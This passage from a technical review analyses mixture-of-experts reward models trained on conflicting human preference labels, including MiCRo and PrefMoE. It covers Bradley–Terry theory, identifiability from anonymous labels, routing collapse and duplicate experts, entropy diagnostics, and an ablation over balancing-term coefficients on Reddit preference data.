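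Suppose two experts have weights 0.7 and 0.3. Expert 1 scores response A 1 point above response B, expert 2 scores A 4 points below B, and the annotator chooses A.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight π_k | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Score difference Δ_k | +1 | −4 |
| Probability of the choice p_k | 0.731 | 0.018 |
| Probability of having produced the label ρ_k | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Push on score difference, mixture loss | 0.266 | 0.010 |
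| Push on score difference, averaged-score loss | 0.436 | 0.187 |
| Push on router logit, mixture loss | +0.290 | −0.290 |
| Push on router logit, averaged-score loss | +0.654 | −0.654 |

Expert 2's prediction for this label was badly wrong, but the mixture loss hardly corrects it because the label almost certainly came from the other subgroup. The averaged-score loss pushes Expert 2 about 18 times as hard towards the majority's choice. Wang, Mu and colleagues say this is why they train on the mixture likelihood, which they expect to make the experts more diverse.

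The mixture loss can widen differences between experts, but random initialisation or something else has to create them first. If all the experts give the same scores, ρ_k equals π_k, the router gets no signal, and the experts receive the same updates as under the averaged-score loss. The mixture loss also gives little correction to any expert that is confidently wrong, so it protects a useless expert as readily as one that has learned a minority's preferences. When Wang, Mu and colleagues retrained MiCRo on comparisons from Reddit, the experts' score differences still had an average correlation of 0.53.

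### What the theorem proves

Shen and colleagues motivate the mixture with a theorem. It states that when people belong to K subgroups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of flexibility in the reward function can remove. Its loss is at least

2 m K · E_x[ Var_k( p̄_k(x) ) ] + H

Here m is the smallest share that any subgroup has on any prompt, and p̄_k(x) is subgroup k's average probability of preferring the first of two responses. H is the average uncertainty left in a label once the subgroup is known.

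The inequality is correct, but it does not distinguish a single model from a mixture. Consider one pair of responses and two subgroups of equal size, which prefer the first response 90% and 20% of the time. The population prefers it 55% of the time. A single reward model can match that rate with a score difference of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which gives a loss of 0.688. A mixture with perfect experts and weights also predicts 55%, so its loss is the same. H is only 0.413 because it is the loss of a predictor that is given each annotator's subgroup. The gap of 0.275 comes from not having that information.

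The proof confirms this reading. It represents the reward model's prediction as a number between 0 and 1 and bounds the distance from that number to each subgroup's probability. No step requires the number to come from a single score difference. The proof therefore also holds for MiCRo's own prediction, so the "irreducible error" applies to MiCRo as well.

The variance term has a further problem. The paper assumes that both responses are independent samples from the same policy. Their order is then arbitrary, so every subgroup prefers the first response half the time on average. Every p̄_k(x) therefore equals 1/2, the variance is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the loss is at least H.

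### Where a single scale does fail

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a narrower claim, that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can't be matched by any single one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for a match. A single model can match all the preference rates for a prompt x if and only if each response y has a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(x, y)/h(x, y′). With three responses, the odds of A beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

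Hidden subgroups can break this rule. Suppose response A has no flaws, B contains a factual slip, and C contains the same slip and is also rude. Half of the annotators deduct 3 points for the slip and ignore rudeness, while the other half deduct 3 points for rudeness and ignore the slip.

| Pair | First half of annotators | Second half | Population | Best single scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
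| B over C | 50.0% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| A over C | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% |

The population's odds are 2.65 for each of the first two pairs, which multiply to 7.0, but the odds of A beating C are 20. The last column shows the best fit possible with one score per response if annotators see the three pairs equally often. It follows from a result by Pukdee and colleagues, who prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the model with the smallest KL divergence (a standard measure of the mismatch between probabilities) from the true rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

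In this example the single scale gets every ranking right and misses the rates by about 4 percentage points. In other cases it can get rankings wrong too. If three subgroups have suitable tastes, most people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The learned ranking can also depend on which pairs appear, and this matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for political groups from 1,519 survey questions by the Pew Research Center. In 306 of them, changing how often each option appears as the alternative could change the ranking that standard preference training would learn.

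Some datasets meet the condition because of how they are built. Pukdee and colleagues show that if one generator writes all the winning responses and another independently writes all the losing ones, a single Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. On such data, a mixture could not predict preference rates better than a sufficiently flexible single model.

A mixture can also help when the context reveals the subgroup. In the earlier 90% and 20% example, the loss could fall from 0.688 to 0.413 if the prompt showed which half of the annotators would judge it. But an ordinary reward model also reads the prompt, and a flexible enough one could learn to apply different standards to different prompts. MiCRo's advantage is therefore over a single linear head with fixed coefficients. A router that receives information about the user has a clearer advantage over a reward model that doesn't.

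### When training and scoring disagree

MiCRo mixes the experts' probabilities both in training and when it predicts a choice. Wang, Mu and colleagues train on the mixed probabilities but output the weighted average of the experts' scores, because reinforcement learning requires one number per response. These two ways of combining the same experts can favour different responses.

The example with weights 0.7 and 0.3 is such a case. The averaged probability that the first response wins is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018, or 0.52, which slightly favours the first response. The averaged score difference is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4), or −0.5, so the finished reward model ranks the second response higher. Expert 2 determines this ranking despite its smaller weight because its score difference is four times as large. Scores are unbounded, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much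 an extreme expert can affect the averaged probability.

More training does not necessarily remove the disagreement. If 52% of annotators choose the first response, the mixture already predicts the labels correctly for this pair, so the expected gradient on both experts and the router is zero. The averaged-score loss would keep changing the experts until the averaged score difference reached about +0.07, which corresponds to 52%.

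Averaging the experts' scores also puts responses back on a single scale, because with prompt-only routing each response to a given prompt gets one number, regardless of the loss used to train the experts. The averaged score therefore cannot exactly represent the rates in the table of flawed responses, even when it is derived from a mixture likelihood that can.

There is some evidence that lower-weighted experts decide outcomes in trained models. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) took the pairs on which each expert had its highest routing weights and checked whether that expert preferred the same response as the full mixture. The two agreed 88% of the time on a large collection of mixed preference data, but only 62% of the time on Reddit comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. With 20 experts, even the highest weight on a pair may have been well below 1,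 which may explain part of the disagreement.

The right verdict depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. Shirali and colleagues argue for the averaged score. Preference data determine each group's scores only up to an added constant, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. They illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader.

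| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like length | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who like brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, yet it beats either alternative in 50.3% of comparisons. Standard training on pooled labels would rank it first. Shirali and colleagues consider this a fault, because no group strongly favours the medium summary.

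Their argument depends on a large score difference meaning that people care a great deal. In a Bradley–Terry model, however, a difference of 4 means only that the subgroup makes the same choice 98% of the time. People can be that consistent about something that hardly matters to them, such as British or American spelling. A developer who averages scores therefore gives extra influence to groups with predictable tastes, even if those tastes are weak.

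Training on the averaged score avoids the mismatch, but it sends every expert the same signal. Using averaged probabilities throughout also avoids it, and works well for labelling pairs, for instance for DPO. For reinforcement learning, the system could score a response by its average probability of beating a fixed set of reference responses, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of references.

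### What anonymous labels leave open

Anonymous labels also may not determine the average score. The two subgroups in the example choose the first response 52% of the time overall, as would a population in which everyone had a score difference of +0.07. The labels for this pair would look the same in both cases, although the average score difference is −0.5 in the first and +0.07 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that without information about the annotators, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score, however many comparisons it has.

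More responses per prompt help to identify the subgroups, within limits. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies two hidden groups that compare n items. If the group sizes are unknown, 2n − 1 unknown numbers have to be determined from at most n(n − 1)/2 preference rates.

| Responses to one prompt | Unknown numbers | Preference rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
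| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

The preference rates outnumber the unknowns only when there are at least five responses, each compared with all the others by many people. Preference datasets for language models often have just two responses and one label per prompt. MiCRo can still find a pattern because it applies the same linear heads to thousands of prompts, so labels on one prompt help it interpret the others. Its subgroups therefore depend on the assumption that the same heads apply to every prompt, and without that assumption other divisions might fit the labels just as well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary comparisons can fail to separate groups with different preferences, and that annotators should give richer feedback.

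Disagreement may not come from subgroups. An even split between two responses can mean that two groups hold opposite views, or that nobody has a preference but the form required a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models indifference as a hidden third answer that the binary form records as a win or a loss. It proves that binary labels alone cannot support decisions that depend on whether people are divided or indifferent. A mixture model fitted to such labels could represent indifference as a conflict between two experts.

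Shirali and colleagues show that knowing only which two labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much score differences vary across the population, and so to approximately correct DPO. In a larger test, they relabelled a standard preference dataset with three simulated types of user, who favoured long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average score. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. To get these labels, they resampled the three types' choices for each pair until they matched, which would be expensive with real people.

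### MiCRo's first-stage results

Shen and colleagues tested whether the heads separate different preferences by training on data with conflicts whose source they knew. They used two datasets in which responses are judged on several attributes. HelpSteer2 has five, including helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine in this experiment, including clarity and humour. They turned each attribute's judgements into preference pairs, removed the pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without attribute names, so the same two responses could appear with opposite labels. RPR is an extreme case because its attributes come in pairs that reverse the preference.

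After training, they tested every head on every attribute and reported the best head for each. On RPR, the best of 10 heads averaged 92.1%, compared with 65.9% for a single head trained on the same mixed labels. On HelpSteer2, the best of 5 heads averaged 81.1%, compared with 76.3% for a single head. The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 40.0% and 6.8%. Prompt-dependent weights contributed a small part of the gains, since the best heads of a mixture with fixed weights reached about 87% on RPR and 80% on HelpSteer2.

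The table below shows the single head and three of the ten MiCRo heads on RPR. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Attribute | Single head | Head 4 | Head 8 | Head 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47.2 | 100.0 | 28.3 | 92.5 |
| Scientific rigour | 33.3 | 95.2 | 21.4 | 89.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3 | 95.8 | 31.0 | 87.3 |
| Creativity | 68.1 | 33.3 | 90.3 | 45.8 |
| Storytelling | 83.8 | 35.0 | 87.5 | 51.3 |
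| Linguistic creativity | 86.5 | 27.9 | 95.2 | 65.4 |
| Humour | 88.1 | 34.5 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| User-friendliness | 79.8 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 87.6 |
| Teaching value | 64.5 | 67.7 | 59.7 | 80.6 |

Although the training labels didn't cover clarity or creativity, head 4 nearly always picks the clearer, more rigorous response while head 8 picks the more imaginative one. Most of the ten heads overlap, however, with two others resembling head 4 and five resembling head 8. Choosing the best of heads 4, 8 and 9 for each attribute gives an average of 91.9%, almost exactly the same as using all ten. HelpSteer2 shows a similar split, with three heads that do best on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and two that do best on complexity and verbosity.

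The spare heads may still have been useful during training. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on RPR was lower with 5 heads and stayed stable once there were more than enough. They also noted that redundant heads tend to receive low weights.

The gain on RPR is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, selecting the best head for each attribute on the test set assumes perfect routing, but a deployed system would have to know which attribute mattered. Second, the single-head baseline was weak, and other single heads do much better. Head 9, also a single linear head on the same backbone, averages 77.1% across the nine attributes without any switching. A single head that Shen and colleagues trained on preference-700K, a large general collection, scored 80.0% on the RPR test set. Much of the 26-point gap therefore reflects what the baseline learned from contradictory labels.

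On ordinary preference data, without deliberately constructed conflicts, the gains are small and don't always appear. Wang, Mu and colleagues retrained both models and compared how often each ranked the chosen response first.

| Training and test data | Backbone | Single head | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comparisons (SHP) | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| preference-700K | Llama, 3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% |
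| preference-700K | Qwen, 8 billion | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| LMArena | Llama, 3 billion | 64.6% | 60.2% |

Routing probably contributed little even to the gain on Reddit. MiCRo's router gave the experts almost equal weights on every prompt there, and an equal average of linear heads is itself a linear head. The gain may have come from the mixture loss training a slightly better linear head.

### PrefMoE: conflicting labels for robots

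*PrefMoE* is the other main attempt to learn experts from conflicting comparisons. Annotators compare pairs of trajectories, which are short recordings of a simulated robot's movements, stored as sequences of states and actions. For the locomotion and maze tasks, the labels come from 100 crowdsourced annotators, who often disagree about the same pair. One annotator might favour speed and another a steady gait.

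The model works in four steps:

1. Two shared encoders process the sequence of states and the sequence of actions separately.
2. A router averages the results over time and produces four routing weights for the whole trajectory.
3. Each of the four experts relates states to actions with its own attention module and gives every moment in the trajectory a reward.
4. The model takes the weighted average of the experts' rewards at each moment and adds them up to get the trajectory's score.

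All four experts contribute to every trajectory's score, which the paper calls soft routing. An added term keeps their average weights roughly equal. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the same averaged scores that the model uses for scoring, but the experts don't get the separate signals that MiCRo's mixture likelihood provides. The router processes each trajectory separately, so the two trajectories in a pair can have different weights.

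The researchers tested the reward model by using it to label a fixed set of robot data with rewards, then training a policy on the labelled data. They compared PrefMoE with a simple network that scores each moment in isolation, with RIME-offline, which filters out suspicious labels, and with PrefMMT, which has the same architecture as PrefMoE but only one expert. The locomotion and maze scores below are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert performance, and the manipulation scores are success rates in per cent.

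| Tasks | Scores each moment alone | RIME-offline | PrefMMT (1 expert) | PrefMoE (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Maze navigation (2) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulation (5) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Reading the whole trajectory accounts for most of the improvement over the simple network. The extra experts add 6.9 points on locomotion (4.2 from the second expert and 2.7 from the third and fourth), 6.4 on mazes and 1.2 on manipulation. PrefMoE has the best score on 11 of the 13 tasks, but PrefMMT clearly beats it at opening a door, 80.8% to 74.7%.

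The paper's explanation is that experts help when annotators apply different criteria, but on simple tasks everyone judges alike. Its best evidence is an experiment that varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of pairs fixed. With 10 annotators, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed about equally well. As the number rose to 100, PrefMMT's score fell sharply while PrefMoE's barely changed.

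Other results fit this explanation less well. According to the text, PrefMMT narrowly wins on the medium-sized maze because annotators didn't disagree there, but in the results table PrefMoE scores 65.1 and PrefMMT 60.4. PrefMoE also handles random errors better than PrefMMT. When the researchers flipped extra labels at random, each additional 10% lowered PrefMoE's locomotion score by about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for PrefMMT and 2.5 for RIME-offline. Random flips don't reflect anyone's criteria, so this robustness must have some other source. The same source could explain part of the result with 100 annotators, whose labels are probably noisier as well as more varied.

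PrefMoE's router also receives no information about who labelled a pair. If two annotators give opposite labels to the same two trajectories, the model still makes one prediction for both, just as a single reward model would. It can learn different standards for different kinds of movement, but not two standards for the same movement. Four experts also have more parameters than one, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with a single expert of equal total size or with four experts given fixed equal weights. Either would show how much of the gain comes from routing.

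## Routing collapse, uniform routing and duplicate experts

Three failures can make a mixture of several experts behave like a single reward model. In routing collapse, the router sends nearly all inputs to the same one or few experts. In uniform routing, it gives every expert about the same weight for every input. Duplicate experts score responses almost identically, so how the router divides inputs among them hardly affects the reward.

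With linear heads on a frozen backbone, each failure keeps the combined head's coefficients nearly constant across prompts. Under collapse, they are the favoured expert's coefficients. Under uniform routing, they are the average over all the experts, and with duplicate experts, they are nearly the same whatever the routing weights. The result can still be a good reward model, but it can't apply different standards to different prompts, and its routing weights don't help explain its scores.

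### Local and global entropy

Collapse and uniform routing call for opposite remedies, so developers need to tell them apart. Wang, Mu and colleagues do this with two versions of normalised entropy, the 0-to-1 measure of how evenly the weights are spread. For local entropy, they take the entropy of the routing weights on each prompt and average the results. For global entropy, they average the weights over all prompts first and take the entropy of that average:

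local entropy = average over prompts of H(π(x)) / log K

global entropy = H(π̄) / log K, where π̄ is the average of π(x) over prompts

with H(π) = −Σ π_k log π_k. Here are some simple cases with four experts and four prompts.

| Routing | Local entropy | Global entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt goes to expert 1 (collapse) | 0 | 0 |
| Every prompt gives each expert 0.25 (uniform) | 1 | 1 |
| Every prompt gives experts 1 and 2 a weight of 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
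| Two prompts go to expert 1 and two to expert 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each prompt goes to a different expert (confident and balanced) | 0 | 1 |

Confident, balanced routing has the same local entropy as collapse (0) and the same global entropy as uniform routing (1), so neither measure alone can detect both failures. A developer who only checks whether the experts have equal total loads is in effect checking global entropy, and would miss uniform routing.

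Global entropy is never lower than local entropy, since averaging distributions can only spread them out. The gap between the two, multiplied by log K, is the mutual information between the prompt and the expert, which measures how much the routing weights depend on the prompt. It is zero in the first three rows, where the weights are the same for every prompt.

Neither entropy can detect duplicate experts, because both depend only on the router. Wang, Mu and colleagues therefore compare the experts' scores too. For every pair of experts, they calculate the correlation between the two experts' score differences across many preference pairs, then average these correlations. An average near 1 means the experts are duplicates.

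### How one expert takes over

Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Experts* that collapse can begin before any learning, because random initial parameters and a random first batch give some experts more weight than others. Those experts receive larger updates, improve sooner and are then given even more weight. Under top-k routing, an expert that the router never selects gets no updates, which Pavlitska and colleagues call the "dying expert" phenomenon.

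Mixtures that compute every expert avoid complete starvation, but an expert's updates can still become very small. Under the mixture loss, the push on expert k's score difference, ρ_k(1 − p_k), shrinks as its routing weight falls. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and give the chosen response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The table shows the pushes at the start and after the weights have moved to 0.95 and 0.05, with the experts' probabilities held constant.

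| | Weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Weights 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the stronger expert | 0.133 | 0.195 |
| Push on the weaker expert | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| Push on the router towards the stronger expert | 0.167 | 0.024 |

At equal weights, the weaker expert gets the larger push because it has more to correct. It could still catch up if it learned faster than the router moved. Once the weights reach 0.95 and 0.05, its push has fallen by a factor of 13, while the stronger expert's has risen by almost half. (These figures describe plain gradient descent. AdamW, the optimiser that Wang, Mu and colleagues use, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which should soften the effect.)

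The same loop can produce specialisation. If the second expert gives better predictions on legal questions, the router will shift weight towards it for those questions, and the expert will then learn mostly from them. Collapse occurs when one expert becomes better than the others on nearly all prompts. This is a particular risk early in training because the router uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a shift towards an expert on one prompt carries over to others.

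### Theories of collapse and recovery

A very simple model is enough to produce the loop. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, gives each of two experts a score that rises a little whenever the router selects it and otherwise decays. If y is the first expert's lead, then on average

dy/dt = a tanh( y / 2T ) − γy + h

Here a is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay, and h is any outside advantage for the first expert. T is the softmax temperature, and a lower temperature makes the weights more extreme. The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' shares.

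With no outside advantage, any lead dies away and the experts return to equal shares if a is below 2γT. When a is above 2γT, equal shares are unstable and one expert comes to dominate. For example, if γ and T are both 1 and a is 3, the dominant expert settles at a share of 93%. With K experts, equal shares become unstable when a exceeds KγT.

The model also explains why collapse persists. In the example, a tiny advantage at the start decides which expert wins, but the other expert later needs an outside advantage of more than 0.42, about a seventh of the reinforcement strength, to displace it. Kiselev's model reinforces experts simply for being selected, whether or not they predict well. It shows that feedback alone can cause collapse, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular reward model is above the threshold.

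*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) does model learning, using a softmax that mixes trainable values as a simplified version of transformer attention. Under logistic loss, one weight goes to 1 and the others to 0, and the value that starts ahead stays ahead. The paper's equations have the same form as those for the averaged-score loss on a single preference pair, if we treat the experts' score differences as the values. But a reward model trains on many prompts, and different experts could lead on different ones. The result therefore gives reason to expect low local entropy, but not necessarily low global entropy. The paper also guarantees only slow convergence, because its bound on the losing weights shrinks with the logarithm of training time.

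Under squared error, by contrast, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) prove in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that every expert keeps some weight in the end if all the experts can freely adjust their outputs to reach a common target. The error shrinks to zero quickly enough for the router to stop changing. If the experts learn slowly, the weights can still become very concentrated during training, and the proof does not rule out very unequal final weights. Reward models normally use logistic loss on partly contradictory labels, which neither theorem covers exactly.

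Xu and colleagues also analyse how long a neglected expert takes to recover once it has become the better one. Softmax slows it down twice. The gradient on the expert's logit is proportional to its weight, and the effect of the logit on the weight is proportional to the weight again. With two experts, a neglected weight p therefore grows as

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² × advantage

where the advantage measures how much more the loss would fall if weight moved to the neglected expert. With an advantage of 1, reaching equal shares takes about 12 units of time from a weight of 0.05, 105 from 0.005 and 1,007 from 0.0005. The mixture loss has the same two factors. In the earlier example, if the experts swapped abilities, the neglected one would initially gain weight about 19 times more slowly from 0.05 than from 0.5.

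With three or more experts, recovery can be much faster. If the experts with most of the weight also perform worst, the router lowers their logits, and softmax shifts some of their weight to all the others, including the neglected one. Recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

Xu and colleagues tested how a neglected expert recovers in a small language model with eight experts per layer. They pushed one expert's average weight down to between 0.5% and 4%, then continued training until it was back to 5%. This took 796 steps on average, counting runs that had not recovered after 1,024 steps as 1,024. When they removed the part of the router's gradient that distinguished the expert from its main rival on one class of news text, recovery took 44 steps longer (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). This suggests that a neglected expert recovers partly through the kinds of input it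 handles well, although the effect was modest.

### Balancing terms, noise and dropout

Since recovery is slow, most remedies try to prevent collapse from the start by adding a term to the training loss. The terms in three reward models look similar but reward quite different routing:

MiCRo: 0.5 × average over prompts of Σ π_k log π_k

PrefMoE: 0.01 × Σ ( π̄_k − 1/K )²

Wang, Mu and colleagues: 0.5 × local entropy − 0.5 × global entropy + 2.0 × average over pairs of experts of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)²

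During training, the averages in the last two are over a batch of examples. Δ_i is expert i's score difference on a preference pair. The table below gives the value of each routing term for four experts, without the coefficients. Training favours lower values.

| Term | Collapse | Uniform routing | Confident, balanced routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRo's entropy term | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| PrefMoE's squared deviation | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
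| Local entropy (sparsity) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus global entropy (balance) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sparsity and balance together | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Shen and colleagues added a term to MiCRo's loss to stop any single expert from dominating. But the term applies to each prompt separately, so it penalises confident routing as heavily as collapse, even when routing is balanced across prompts. With five experts, confident routing on a prompt adds 0.80 more to the loss than uniform routing, after multiplying by the coefficient. A model that guesses at random has a preference loss of 0.69, so confident routing would rarely reduce the preference loss enough to offset the penalty. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained MiCRo on Reddit comparisons, its local entropy was 1.000. Their own sparsity term is the same quantity as MiCRo's term, with the opposite sign.

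*PrefMoE* instead penalises unequal average weights, so the router can still strongly favour one expert on an individual trajectory. It reports that without this term, routing collapsed to one expert within the first 1,000 of 10,000 epochs. The weighted penalty would be only 0.0075 even under total collapse, so a small penalty appears to be enough if it acts before one expert's weight grows much larger than the others'. However, the term does not discourage uniform routing, and the paper reports that the router drifts towards equal weights on tasks where annotators agree, such as opening a door.

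The size of the penalty needed depends on the strength of the feedback. Kiselev added a penalty of the same form to a small model with two experts and a built-in bias towards one of them. Small penalties left the model close to collapse. Beyond a certain point, both the imbalance and the prediction error fell sharply.

Balancing terms can fail to prevent collapse. Pavlitska and colleagues trained image classifiers with eight experts and a standard balancing term called the switch loss, and some experts still received hardly any inputs. When they also trained the classifiers to resist deliberately altered images, the few experts in use got most of that training, and some then resisted such images better on their own than the whole mixture did. A term based on the entropy of the average weights, like the global balance term, gave better resistance in nearly all configurations.

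Another remedy is to add small random noise to the router's logits during training, which can make it select other experts. This matters most under top-k routing. To avoid collapse, Wang, Mu and colleagues apply jitter noise of 0.25 to the router in all their mixtures, along with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of its units at each step. Even their version with no added loss terms therefore has some protection.

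When the method's sparsity and balance terms have equal coefficients, they add up to the coefficient times (local entropy minus global entropy). Training therefore favours routing that depends strongly on the prompt, with global entropy well above local entropy. Any confident, equal division of prompts among the experts satisfies both terms, even if the division makes no sense. The terms also don't directly affect the experts' scores, so they can't prevent duplicate experts.

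The diversity term discourages duplicate experts by penalising correlation between their score differences. Correlation ignores scale, so rescaling an expert's scores does not reduce the penalty. But an expert with random scores would also be uncorrelated with the rest, so the term must be combined with the preference loss, which favours experts that predict people's choices.

The balance and diversity terms are both noisy in small batches, such as the batches of 16 that Wang, Mu and colleagues use. With five experts, a perfectly balanced and confident router would have an average global entropy of only about 0.92 within a batch, because 16 prompts rarely spread evenly across the experts. Two unrelated experts would still have an average squared correlation of about 0.07. PrefMoE's batches of 256 largely avoid this problem.

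### Twenty-seven settings on Reddit data

Wang, Mu and colleagues varied the three coefficients, with the model and data fixed, to find out which terms matter. The backbone is GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the same frozen reward model that MiCRo uses. Five linear heads and a router with one hidden layer of 128 units sit on top of it. They trained with the mixture likelihood for three epochs, because shorter training produced little specialisation. The experts' learning rate is four times the router's.

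The data come from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of replies, in which the chosen reply is the one with more votes. Wang, Mu and colleagues kept pairs in which both replies had more than three likes. They removed two of the 18 subforums because fixed phrases in their posts would have revealed the source. They grouped the other 16 into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), which they used for evaluation but not for training. There are 36,000 training pairs, 4,000 validation pairs and 1,497 test pairs.

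Academic questions make up 41% of the test set and fiction 16%, so five experts with equal shares can't match the categories exactly. This may be why the model that routed the garlic question ended up with two academic experts.

The grid covers three values for each coefficient, or 27 settings, and the table shows seven of them. Specialisation is the number of percentage points by which an expert beats the average expert on its main category.

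| Sparsity | Balance | Diversity | Local entropy | Global entropy | Expert correlation | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | −1.00 | 70.67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | −0.57 | 70.24% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.493 | −0.27 | 71.17% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.47 | 71.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 0.06 | 71.39% |
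| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 5.77 | 69.62% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 1.35 | 70.54% |

The router gave the experts almost equal weights when no terms were added to the loss. The backbone was already a reward model, so the heads probably learned similar scores, and the mixture loss gives the router almost no training signal when their scores are similar. PrefMoE's routing collapsed without its balancing term, but PrefMoE has larger experts, trains for many more epochs and uses the averaged-score loss. Any of these differences could explain why its routing collapsed instead of staying nearly uniform.

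Using the sparsity term alone caused complete collapse. The term has the same value whether all prompts go to one expert or to different ones, so it does not stop an expert that leads early from receiving every prompt. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) warns of the same danger for a similar term that rewards concentrated weights, and pairs that term with a correction against experts the router has favoured in the past. Using the balance term alone gave uniform routing, which satisfies that term perfectly.

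Using the sparsity and balance terms without the diversity term produced duplicate experts. Their correlation was 0.782, even higher than with no added terms, and they had practically no specialisation. The run still looked successful by its entropies, because the router was confident and used all five experts about equally. The router's division also barely followed the four categories, as only 43% of the prompts with the highest weight on an expert came from that expert's main category.

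Duplicate experts do little harm to the scores, and a developer can remove them after training. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data, which they say makes the model smaller without lowering accuracy. But merging can't give the model the distinct experts it lacked.

Adding the diversity term to sparsity and balance raised specialisation from 0.06 to 5.77, the highest in the grid, but diversity alone led to near collapse. A likely reason is that one way of scoring predicts votes better than any other on this backbone. If the experts have to be uncorrelated, only one can use it, and the router stops using the rest. The preference loss then has almost no effect on the unused experts, so the diversity term can make them different without making them useful. Low correlation between experts in a collapsed model is therefore not evidence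 of specialisation.

The last row shows that routing can nearly collapse when the balance term is too weak. With a sparsity coefficient of 1.0 and a balance coefficient of 0.5, routing stayed balanced without the diversity term but nearly collapsed with it. This near-collapse does not minimise the loss. Confident, balanced routing would have lowered the two routing terms by about 0.4 in total, probably much more than it would have raised the preference loss. Training seems to have got stuck, as one would expect if neglected experts recover slowly. In all six settings that produced distinct experts, the balance coefficient was at least as large as the sparsity coefficient.

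Wang, Mu and colleagues recommend adjusting sparsity and balance first, until the entropies look right, and then adding diversity. For a larger dataset with 20 experts, they doubled the balance coefficient to 1.0 to prevent collapse. Three experts in that model that handled requests for advice still received weight on much the same prompts, and one of them had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 with the other two. The diversity term does not penalise this kind of overlap because it compares scores, not routing weights.

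### Why accuracy hides collapse

The next table groups all 27 runs by their entropies and expert correlation.

| Result | Runs | Expert correlation | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform routing | 7 | 0.110 to 0.556 | −1.00 to 0.84 | 70.67 to 71.92% |
| Collapse or near collapse | 10 | −0.028 to 0.743 | −1.23 to 1.35 | 70.05 to 71.44% |
| Balanced duplicates | 4 | 0.746 to 0.783 | −0.06 to 0.38 | 70.31 to 71.40% |
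| Distinct experts | 6 | 0.009 to 0.072 | 3.34 to 5.77 | 66.15 to 69.62% |

The three failures have overlapping accuracies, all close to the 70.71% that an ordinary single head averaged over three runs. This is expected, since each failure turns the mixture into something close to a single head. But all six runs with distinct experts were less accurate than every failed run. A developer who chose the setting with the highest accuracy would get uniform routing, with a local entropy of 1.000.

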